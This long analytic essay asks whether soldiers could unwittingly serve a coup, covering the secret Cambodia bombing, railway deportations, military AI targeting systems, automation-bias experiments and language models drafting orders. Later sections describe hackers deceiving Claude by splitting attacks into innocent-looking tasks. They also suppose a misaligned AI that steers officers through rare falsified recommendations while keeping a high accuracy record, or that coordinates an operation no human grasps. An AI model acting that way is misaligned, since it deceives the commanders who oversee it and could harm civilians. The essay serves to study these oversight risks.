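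In March 1969 President Richard Nixon started bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral, and kept it secret from the public and nearly all of Congress. The bombing, called Operation Menu, lasted fourteen months. B-52 bombers flew 3,875 sorties (flights by single aircraft) and dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs on six base areas, according to *Air War over South Vietnam*, an official Air Force history (Nalty, 2000).

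B-52s were already bombing targets in South Vietnam, and Menu borrowed their paperwork. According to Hersh (1983), in *Cambodia*, the system was the work of Colonel Ray Sitton, a bomber specialist at the Pentagon. Nalty describes how a mission went:

1. **Request:** General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, made two requests. One went through normal channels and named a target in South Vietnam near the border. The other went over a special link and named the real target in Cambodia.
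2. **Approval:** The normal request received the usual review, a time and an identifying title. The secret one went up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, and then to the defence secretary, Melvin Laird.
3. **Launch:** The air division on Guam sent the bombers out under the title and time of the South Vietnamese mission. Their course took them close to the cover target, which they could bomb instead if the weather was bad or equipment failed.
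4. **Release:** At night, a radar station on the ground guided the bombers to the real target and told them when to drop their bombs.
5. **Report:** The radar crew destroyed its calculations and sent in a summary showing the flight path to the cover target. A routine message gave the hours flown, fuel burned and bombs dropped, while a secure channel carried the true result.

Supply officers needed to know how much fuel and how many bombs to replace, and the routine paperwork gave them the right figures. Only the location was false, and not for every aircraft. Hersh says twelve of the sixty bombers assigned to the first raid were to attack targets in South Vietnam.

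Roughly one in five of the B-52 sorties that the Air Force listed for South Vietnam during those months hit Cambodia instead. An auditor who picked entries at random would soon have found a false one, but it would have matched the original request, the approval and the fuel records. To learn that it was false, he would have had to ask the crew or check the ground for bomb damage.

### Who knew about the bombing

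Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, suggested not telling the bomber crews where they were going. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017), he learned this would not work because the pilots and navigators would see from their own instruments that they were over Cambodia. The commander on Guam therefore briefed them personally.

| Group | Their part | What they knew |
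|---|---|---|
| Pilots and navigators | Flew the bombers to the release point | They were bombing Cambodia |
| The rest of each crew | Did their usual jobs on a night mission | Their briefing had named South Vietnam |
| Radar bombing crews | Worked out where to drop the bombs | The target was in Cambodia |
| Radar surveillance teams | Tracked the flights near the border | The target was in Cambodia |
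| Supply and personnel staff | Replaced fuel, bombs and crews | Correct quantities and a false location |
| Secretary of the Air Force | Headed the service's civilian leadership | Nobody had told him |

Accounts differ on how much the briefing revealed. Hersh writes that selected crews were told only to expect special instructions from a radar station, while a summary held by Texas Tech University says navigators were told that new coordinates would come at the last minute. In either case, they could work out during the flight what the briefing had left out.

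Dividing an operation into routine orders works best when everyone can carry on as usual. The surveillance teams' usual job would have interfered, because they normally warned bombers that were about to cross into Cambodia. An officer from Seventh Air Force headquarters had to visit the site and tell the technicians not to give the warning, which revealed the secret to them.

So only some of the people who carried out the bombing did so unwittingly. The people who steered the aircraft and worked out where the bombs would fall knew the target, but the rest of each crew did not. Most of those who didn't know were people who might have asked questions afterwards. In 1973 the Pentagon told Congress that people without a need to know "could not perceive a difference between Menu and any other sorties". This was true of officials reading the reports in Washington, but it was hardly true of the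 navigators.

The behaviour of those who knew is more troubling for the refusal argument. Hersh says that none of the men at the radar sites reported the bombing until the investigations of 1973. They had reasons to obey, since the orders came from their real superiors, with the president's approval, and the targets were bases from which enemy troops attacked Americans. General Bruce Palmer objected that the system forced the military to lie in public, but he still called the bombing "a perfectly legitimate wartime operation". Others thought that Nixon had no right to wage war in a neutral country behind Congress's back. Soldiers who obeyed this order might have refused one to act against their own government, so their obedience is weak evidence of how soldiers would behave in a coup.

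The one refusal was over the danger of a mission, not the secrecy. After the first raid, a helicopter landed a thirteen-man reconnaissance team at the bomb site to pick up stunned survivors. The North Vietnamese there could still fight, and only four of the team lived long enough to reach cover. When headquarters ordered in a second team that morning, Hersh reports, the men swore and would not go. The first team had gone in with a false belief about the danger, but the second team knew what had happened to the first.

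### Hal Knight and the Senate

Major Hal Knight supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa, an air base in South Vietnam. On the afternoon before a mission, a courier brought him the real targets in a manila envelope. After the mission, he burned every piece of paper that showed where the bombs had gone and reported the cover target as the one bombed. He testified that he helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions, according to a summary in American Heritage.

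This work was plainly not routine. Knight told senators that the Air Force had taught its officers to regard such reports as "pretty near sacred" and that falsifying one could bring the most severe punishment. He also believed the secrecy was meant to hide the bombing from the public and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, but he complied. The Air & Space Forces Association reports that his misgivings later led to two bad ratings. The Air Force passed him over for promotion, and he resigned.

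Knight was also worried that, as he testified, he could have replaced the coordinates with those of a nearby town without anyone knowing. He may have overstated this, because low-flying observation planes inspected the damage after many of the raids and might have noticed that the bombs had missed. But the calculations that would have proved it had been burned. The secrecy that kept the bombing from Congress might also have let a major bomb the wrong target without Nixon finding out.

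In December 1972 Knight wrote about the bombing to Senator William Proxmire, who passed the letter to Senator Harold Hughes of the Armed Services Committee. In March 1973 the committee asked the Pentagon for its records of air operations in Cambodia, and the reply left out every B-52 raid before May 1970. On 12 July Hughes asked General George Brown about the raids. Brown had commanded Seventh Air Force during the bombing and now needed the committee's approval for a new post. He asked for a closed session and then confirmed the raids. Four days later the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, acknowledged them. The committee's hearings ran from 16 July to 9 August and included testimony from Abrams and General Earle Wheeler, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to Clemson University's *Vietnam War Bibliography*.

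Once the operation was public, the men at the top described their parts as harmless. Laird said he had approved a separate reporting procedure but no falsification. Kissinger said the White House had neither ordered nor known of any false records, and called them deplorable. Wheeler said the military had devised the mechanics of the reporting but had not intended to deceive, since the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. Wheeler had also testified that Nixon personally ordered him not to tell any member of Congress, as Robert Drinan reminded fellow congressmen in a debate preserved by the WPA Film Library. The White House did tell a few trusted members. The division of labour that had kept supply officers ignorant made it hard to say who was responsible for the lie. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee declined to include the false records among its charges against Nixon.

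### The railway staff

The deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps depended on office routine. In *The Destruction of the European Jews* and later work on the German railways, the historian Raul Hilberg described how the Reichsbahn, the state railway, transported them using the same procedures as for other passengers. Railway officials found rolling stock, fitted the trains into the timetable and billed the SS a one-way third-class fare for each person. Children under ten travelled at half price, those under four travelled free, and groups of 400 or more got a discount.

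In Claude Lanzmann's film *Shoah* (1985), Hilberg explained a timetable order for trains to Treblinka, a death camp in occupied Poland. The order carried only a low marking for internal use. Hilberg thought a secret stamp would have made the many clerks and stationmasters who handled it more curious.

How much railway staff knew probably depended on their jobs. Walter Stier, who had scheduled special trains in occupied Poland, told Lanzmann that he had never left his desk and had thought Treblinka was an ordinary camp. This is hard to believe of someone in his position, because the timetables showed one full train after another going to a small station and returning empty. Officials at the top of the railway certainly knew. In July 1942 Albert Ganzenmüller, the second-ranking official in the transport ministry, wrote to Heinrich Himmler's chief of staff that a train with 5,000 Jews was leaving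 Warsaw for Treblinka every day. Drivers and station staff near the camps could see, hear and smell much of what was happening. A clerk in Germany who calculated fares may have known only that the passengers would not be coming back, though that was reason enough to be suspicious.

Hilberg did not regard these men as dupes. He saw the division of labour as one of the excuses that let them carry on, since each could tell himself that he was a small part of a process that would continue without him. A railwayman who suspected the truth had to decide only whether to clear a train, not whether to kill anyone. If Hilberg was right, routine work can weaken a person's willingness to refuse even when he could recognise the wrong.

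Stier, like soldiers after a failed coup, had a strong incentive to say he hadn't known. His case is also a poor guide to how soldiers would behave if they believed in their government and discovered that someone was misusing their work, because the railway staff served a dictatorship that had openly persecuted Jews for years.

### Truck drivers and a supposed prank

Some people have played a central part in an attack while apparently knowing nothing about it. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones, by President Volodymyr Zelensky's count, at air bases deep inside Russia. Trucks had carried the drones close to the bases under the roofs of wooden cabins, and the roofs then opened by remote control. According to Russian news reports, the drivers said they thought they were delivering cabins and that someone had phoned to tell them where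 to stop.

The drivers were talking to Russian investigators, so they were unlikely to admit to knowingly helping Ukraine. Still, their story is plausible. Zelensky said the people who had assisted the operation left Russia before the attack, and a driver who knew what was on his truck would presumably have wanted to leave too. The job also required nothing unusual of the drivers, since hauliers often carry loads they haven't inspected to customers they have never met.

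The killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, went further, because the people who carried out the fatal act may not have known what they were doing. On 13 February 2017, at Kuala Lumpur's airport, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face, and he died soon afterwards. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said that men they took for television producers had hired them to play pranks on strangers, and that they had already done several. If that is true, the earlier pranks had made the attack seem routine to them.

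Malaysian prosecutors did not believe the women, and pointed to airport footage of them hurrying to washrooms afterwards, which suggested that they knew the liquid was dangerous. In August 2018 the judge found enough evidence of a planned conspiracy for the trial to continue. But the prosecution dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in March 2019, after lobbying by Indonesia, and Huong pleaded guilty the next month to the lesser offence of causing hurt. The court therefore never ruled on whether they had been deceived. Several North Korean suspects had left Malaysia on the day of the killing, leaving the women to face a possible death sentence. It would be strange for anyone who understood the plan to accept that risk.

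Neither case involves soldiers or orders. The drivers and the women worked for pay and could have turned the job down without facing a court martial, so their cooperation is more striking. But they lacked the colleagues, regulations and chain of command that a soldier can consult. Consulting them may still only confirm what the soldier has already heard.

### Acts that division cannot disguise

Kim's attackers could take him for an ordinary passenger, but a soldier sent to arrest the prime minister would recognise the prisoner, and one ordered to fire on a legislature would see the building and the people in it. Someone could divide the work of getting either soldier there among many people, but the soldier would still see what the last task was. Lieutenant Schlee went along with the cordon in Berlin until he heard that the guard was to fight other Germans.

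A cover story can still make such an act seem justified, but this is riskier for the plotters because the soldier knows he is doing something extraordinary and has reason to ask who ordered it.

Soldiers who recognise what they are being ordered to do may still obey. In October 1993 Russian tank crews shelled their country's parliament building on the orders of President Boris Yeltsin, whose conflict with the legislature was public. The crews could see what they were firing at. Menu's navigators also knew where they were, and Willi Herold's men knew that they were shooting prisoners.

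The main danger of dividing an operation may be that fewer people have to face that choice. In Tokyo in 1945, about a dozen officers knew of the plot while around 1,000 soldiers held the palace grounds. Hundreds of people get a chance to refuse if everyone has to understand a coup for it to work, but if unwitting soldiers can close the roads, guard the gates and drive the trucks, the plotters may need only a few dozen knowing accomplices for the rest. A few dozen willing people are much easier to find than a thousand. This is an inference from how such operations are built, since nobody has measured how far division lowers the number. The plotters could also lose the unwitting soldiers' help once those soldiers learn what the others have done, because they may change sides.

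### Who puts the parts together?

Conspirators who divide an operation keep most participants ignorant, but they still need some people who know a great deal to make the separate tasks fit together. In Menu, the secret mission had to share the cover mission's title and time, the radar crew needed the new coordinates a few hours beforehand, and the false report had to match the original request. Abrams, the Joint Chiefs, Laird and the commander on Guam all knew the real target, and Sitton carried papers by hand to his superiors. Any of them could have objected or told others about the operation.

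An AI system might do the clerical work of matching times, writing a separate instruction for each unit and keeping two sets of records consistent. Unlike a human officer, it wouldn't resign and write to a senator. In principle, a misaligned AI could then run an operation that no human understood as a whole, though no known military operation has worked like this.

In the nearest recorded case, people gave the orders and an AI was among those deceived. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to break into organisations' computers. The hackers divided the attacks into small technical tasks that seemed innocent on their own, and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude did most of the work, while the hackers chose the targets and made the main decisions. A model trained to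 refuse to help with a coup could, like a soldier, be misled this way if it saw only one piece of the plan.

An AI coordinator would face difficulties that the hackers did not. It would have to get soldiers to accept its tasks, either through a real commander's authority or by impersonating one. It would also have to adjust when events disrupted the plan, for example when a convoy arrived early or two sergeants compared their instructions. Menu's planners had an alternative target ready for bad weather, and they could send an officer to a radar site to explain in person which warning to leave out. An AI would have to make that request by message or telephone, and the technician might well ask why.

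## What happens when an officer passes on a machine's recommendation as an order?

A misaligned AI would not need to forge an order if a real commander took its advice and gave the order himself. Armies already use decision-support systems, which are software that gives a commander assessments, targets or options and leaves the formal decision to him.

Such software's influence over soldiers depends on how closely officers check its recommendations. Many writers on military AI expect officers to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experiments on cadets and serving soldiers have found less of it than these writers expect. But the cadets could examine the evidence themselves, which a commander with a list of recommendations often can't do.

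### From a camera to a roadblock

Suppose a drone films three covered trucks on a road outside a city. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, vision software detects and tracks objects on a screen and sorts each into a category from its library, such as "vehicle" or "person". In this example, it labels the trucks as military transport, and such labels are right nine times in ten. Another program links a phone in the first truck to an armed group, and such links are right eight times in ten.

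The system infers from these two findings that the trucks are carrying weapons. If the inference holds only when both findings are right, and their errors are independent, its chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent.

The battalion commander sees three options on his screen: keep watching the trucks, stop them, or destroy them. The system recommends stopping them. He agrees, and a company receives an order in his name to stop three trucks carrying weapons and to expect armed drivers.

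| Stage | What someone can still see | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The trucks, the road and the other traffic | Anything outside the frame |
| Models | Two findings, each with its reliability | Innocent explanations, such as a borrowed phone |
| Commander's screen | "Probable weapons transport" and three ranked options | The two reliability figures and most of the film |
| Order | A task and a reason, in the commander's name | The word "probable", the other options and the machine |
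| Roadblock | Three trucks that the sergeant says are carrying weapons | Any sign that someone was unsure |

Headquarters have always simplified orders this way. A commander acting on a human analyst's guess might also leave out the analyst's doubts, and soldiers at a roadblock have little use for a page of probabilities. But he could ask the analyst how she knew. If he asks the software the same thing, the answer comes from the system he is trying to check.

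Some of what the order leaves out was never visible to the commander. For example, someone at the company that built the system may have decided that 70 per cent counts as "probable". Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that political and ethical choices built into such systems become invisible to commanders, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

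The order to stop the trucks is legitimate even if they turn out to be full of flour. A callback would not expose the mistake, because the commander believes what the order says. The soldiers therefore depend on how well he judged the recommendation before approving it.

### Do people defer to machines?

People have died because crews trusted machines too much and because they trusted them too little. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts. Crews had usually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly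 identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

In 2024, Horowitz and Kahn published the largest experiment on the question. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

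Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. People with the least background switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a little more 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this, but the differences are modest. The rates show how easily an AI could sway people, but they don't measure how often it misled them, because switching was sometimes right.

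Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes directly in a follow-up at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025, 236 cadets did the same task, and the researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds in which the AI had contradicted a participant's first answer.

| Outcome, as a share of those rounds | Cadets | Public |
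|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These shares include rounds with good advice as well as bad. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Some of those who rejected good advice may have been confident in their own answer rather than distrustful of the AI.

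The cadets had more training in AI than the public sample, but Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training caused the difference. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part. Cadets are also students who have not yet commanded anyone in a war.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real conditions. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no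 evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Senior American officers also seem to be selective about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. It asked about imaginary AI systems that differed in several features at once, to see which features affected trust. The officers trusted AI more if it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose, left a human some control and had international oversight. The survey measured what officers say they would trust, which may differ from what they do in real operations.

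Research outside the military suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks suited to their work, while many of the other nine used paid online participants who had little reason to be careful.

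According to a figure cited by Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the cadets' 8 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that the cadets committed themselves to an answer before they saw the AI's, while people who see the machine's answer first have no earlier answer of their own to defend.

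A commander is often in that weaker position, because he sees the recommendation first and may never see the film. The aircraft experiments also couldn't test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. If the system had received a report that the trucks belonged to a charity but had not shown it to the commander, he could not have taken it into account.

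Time pressure matters too, though the evidence is thin. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on people reading medical samples with AI help, time pressure seemed to worsen the effects of automation bias but did not make it more frequent. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, argues in a Modern War Institute article that as decisions speed up, commanders will have less time to understand a system's reasoning. He thinks inexperienced leaders may defer to the system more than veterans do.

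### Lavender and the twenty seconds

In 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had relied heavily on an AI system called Lavender early in the war in Gaza. Lavender assigned people a level of suspicion based on their behaviour, social networks and other data. According to the allegations summarised in CIGI's *AI at War*, Lavender identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and marked their homes as potential targets. Officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent.

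At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 people would be wrongly listed. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of deaths.

The army disputes this account. In a statement quoted in a column on Today in the Markets, it said the system was a database that human analysts used to verify targets they had already identified. It also said its procedures require an individual assessment of each target, covering the expected military advantage and collateral damage. An article in the Israeli legal journal *JUSTICE* says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, though it lists automation bias among the challenges of using AI.

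Kahn and colleagues side with the army on how long decisions took. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

Outsiders can't determine how long each officer took. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the experiments on automation bias may be testing for the wrong cause. An officer who follows a rule to accept any target above a certain score is obeying his superiors, and he may have no bias towards machines. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Such rules might also explain why Israeli soldiers were wary of AI in an experiment while Israeli officers reportedly approved its targets in seconds. A reader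 commenting under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, suggests another explanation, that people behave differently when researchers are watching them.

The volume of recommendations may matter more than the time spent on each. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that finds fifty a day. Armies have often held back partly because they could not find and strike every target the law allowed, and he argues that AI removes this limit even if every target is lawful. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes the harsher accusation that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

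Even careful officers would let many mistakes through at that rate. Fifty recommendations a day is 18,250 a year. Suppose one in ten is wrong and officers accept only 8 per cent of the wrong ones, about the same share as the cadets. They would turn 146 mistakes a year into orders, more than all the targets in the human process.

A pilot or gun crew could not tell these orders from any others. They would receive coordinates and a time from their own headquarters, whether an officer had spent twenty seconds or two hours reviewing the target.

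### American systems in 2026

The main American decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

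US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, and the United States hit thousands of targets in a short period. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury.

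That much is reasonably well established, but far less is public about how long officers spent on each target, how often they rejected a machine's suggestion, or which strikes began with one. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. A deadly strike on an Iranian school during the war had also raised questions about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. A strike can go wrong because of old data, a wrong label or an officer's misjudgment, so the deaths there do not by themselves show that anyone deferred to a machine.

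In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The January strategy that announced the project, quoted by Defense One (2026), described support for more than choosing targets, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

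Even if the department's assurance is true, the software can still have a great deal of influence. Suppose the agents go through 10,000 reports and show a commander three options. He chooses freely among them, but the agents have already discarded everything else, and he can't easily know what he would have thought of it.

It may also be hard to find out afterwards why they chose those three. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a defence intelligence security official says that many Pentagon offices are starting to use agents, that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. The official does not work on Agent Network, so these comments are about the department as a whole.

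### What a human in the loop secures

A "human in the loop" rule requires a person to approve what a machine proposes before anyone acts on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to something like this in Shenzhen in November 2026 (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said, "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). SI, or superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Bessent added that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

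China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

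An officer who approves a target in a few seconds, using only the system's own summary, would meet Bessent's wording because he is involved. Whether he meets China's wording depends on what control means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The commander in the earlier example wanted to stop a weapons shipment. If the system regularly sends his soldiers after flour shipments instead, he is not in control by this definition, even though he approved every order.

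An officer's approval still means that a person can be held legally responsible, and that this person has a chance to stop an order that is plainly wrong. The Israeli experiment suggests that people use this chance most when they expect a strike to do a lot of harm. But an officer can catch a mistake that looks plausible only if he has time to check and a source of information independent of the system.

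An officer's approval rate doesn't show whether he has been checking the recommendations. Officers who approve 95 per cent of them might be rejecting only the mistakes of a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, or they might be rejecting one in twenty at random to look diligent, in which case their approval is no evidence that a recommendation is right. An army could find out by inserting recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officers approve, which is roughly what the aircraft experiments did.

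Bessent's ban on autonomy also applies only to major military actions. Closing a road or moving a fuel truck would hardly count as one, and soldiers could contribute to a seizure of power by carrying out many such orders.

### Error and deliberate steering

All of these cases concern error. No public evidence suggests that Lavender, Maven or Agent Network has tried to steer officers towards goals of its own. Chin and colleagues point out that an AI can disrupt things enough for people to lose control even if it gains none itself, so errors are still serious. But they would rarely add up to a coup, because they don't all lead towards the same outcome.

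A misaligned system could give honest advice until a false recommendation would be useful. If it falsified one recommendation in 10,000, it would still score 99.99 per cent on a test of average accuracy. Its good record would also make officers less careful. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

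The experiments are only indirect evidence of whether an AI could steer officers, and they may understate the risk. In the aircraft task, the errors in the suggestions were random, and on the easier rounds participants could check them against a guide. A deceptive AI could choose falsehoods that its user couldn't check. It could also add the kind of supporting detail that made Israeli soldiers as willing to trust software as they were to trust human analysts.

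Deliberate steering also has difficulties. The system would have to anticipate that a human analyst, a patrol or another country's intelligence service might contradict the false report. An officer told that parliament was harbouring terrorists would probably want more evidence before sending troops, if he resembled the soldiers who grew warier of AI as the expected harm increased. He might be less careful about a recommendation to put a checkpoint on a quiet road. Lushenko's officers trusted AI more for non-lethal purposes, but none of these experiments tested whether officers would question such a routine recommendation.

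## Who wrote the order when language models do the staff work?

After a commander accepts a recommendation, his staff turn it into an order that other people can carry out. Staff officers now give parts of that work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a misaligned AI, or someone who had tampered with one, added a sentence to a draft that the commander then signed, the order would still be his, but his headquarters might be unable to tell where the sentence came from.

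### From guidance to a written order

Staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything that bears on an operation, as Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain. Armies plan in different ways, but the work usually goes roughly like this:

1. **Guidance:** The commander tells the staff what he wants to achieve and what limits to respect.
2. **Estimates:** Each section of the staff keeps a running estimate of its own subject. The supply section might estimate that fuel will last four days.
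3. **Courses of action:** The staff works out several alternative plans, called courses of action, and tests each against what the enemy might do.
4. **Decision:** The commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
5. **Order:** The staff writes out the chosen plan, with a task for each unit and annexes on matters such as transport and communications.

Staff products are the documents that a headquarters prepares for its commander. A language model can help with all of them, by summarising the reports behind an estimate, proposing courses of action or drafting the order. Richards and Arrington would start with the running estimate because large staffs spend so much time on it.

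A false statement in an estimate would be particularly hard to trace, since everything written later is based on the estimate. If the estimate wrongly lists a bridge as impassable, the planners will send every convoy another way, and a reviewer who compares the order with the estimate will find no discrepancy.

### What the US military uses

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its main portal for AI tools, on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The number of people in the department using AI rose from about 80,000 that month to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a further rise. Training has not kept up. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for it, about one for every thirty users, and there was still a waiting list.

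Most published examples are routine paperwork. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, mentioned job descriptions and an annual report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of 200. He said he was talking about the average employee, not "the warfighters in Central Command".

ChatGPT Mil joined the platform on 31 August 2026 for unclassified work that includes planning and logistics, according to the Department of War. An OpenAI official suggested in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that logisticians could use it to draft transport requirements, and that Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, could use it to streamline planning. Officials from both organisations said they did not want the platform's models used for combat.

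None of these examples is an operation order, but a transport requirement can become the paragraph of an order that sends forty trucks to a particular street. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a plain-language guide for Marines, lists "most operational planning" among the permitted uses, provided the information is unclassified. The platform has also reached combat units. A Pentagon task force is streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

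The rule against classified information should keep most wartime orders off GenAI.mil for now, although the Marine guide mentions plans to extend the platform to classified networks. The rule offers less protection against a coup, because a peacetime order to guard a road in the capital may well be unclassified.

### The Nellis experiment

In September 2025 the US Air Force compared AI tools with human planners at a Nellis Air Force Base unit in downtown Las Vegas. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied the tools, which may not all have been language models. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a navy ship that had broken down and was drifting.

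*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, by Henley, reports that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's options "viable and tactically valid". Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options passed. The timings are rough, because the same account describes the tools as up to 90 per cent faster, which would put them at nearly two minutes.

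Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97 per cent figure had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written briefing into a form its software could use. The human planners worked on unfamiliar problems under deliberate stress, with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

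Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who used the tools, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good starting point. Her estimate is more believable than the comparison of 97 with 48, which is little evidence of how experienced planners do familiar work. In an earlier test in the same series, the software was only about as accurate as the humans, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

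The speed advantage is better supported because it appeared in both tests. In the earlier test, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all the machine-made plans would have worked. As with Agent Network, the commander would depend on whatever narrowed the list for him.

A high viability score also doesn't protect against a coup, because a plan to surround a parliament could score very well. Richards and Arrington explain that a high score essentially means a plan could work with the fuel and forces available.

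### How a sentence loses its author

Suppose a captain in the supply section asks ChatGPT Mil for a paragraph on moving a company by truck. He changes two sentences and pastes the result into a shared document. A major merges it with paragraphs from four other officers and has Gemini shorten the whole text. The chief of staff rewrites the opening, and the commander signs the order. At the company, a clerk retypes the part that concerns his unit, and a lieutenant reads out the main points to his sergeants.

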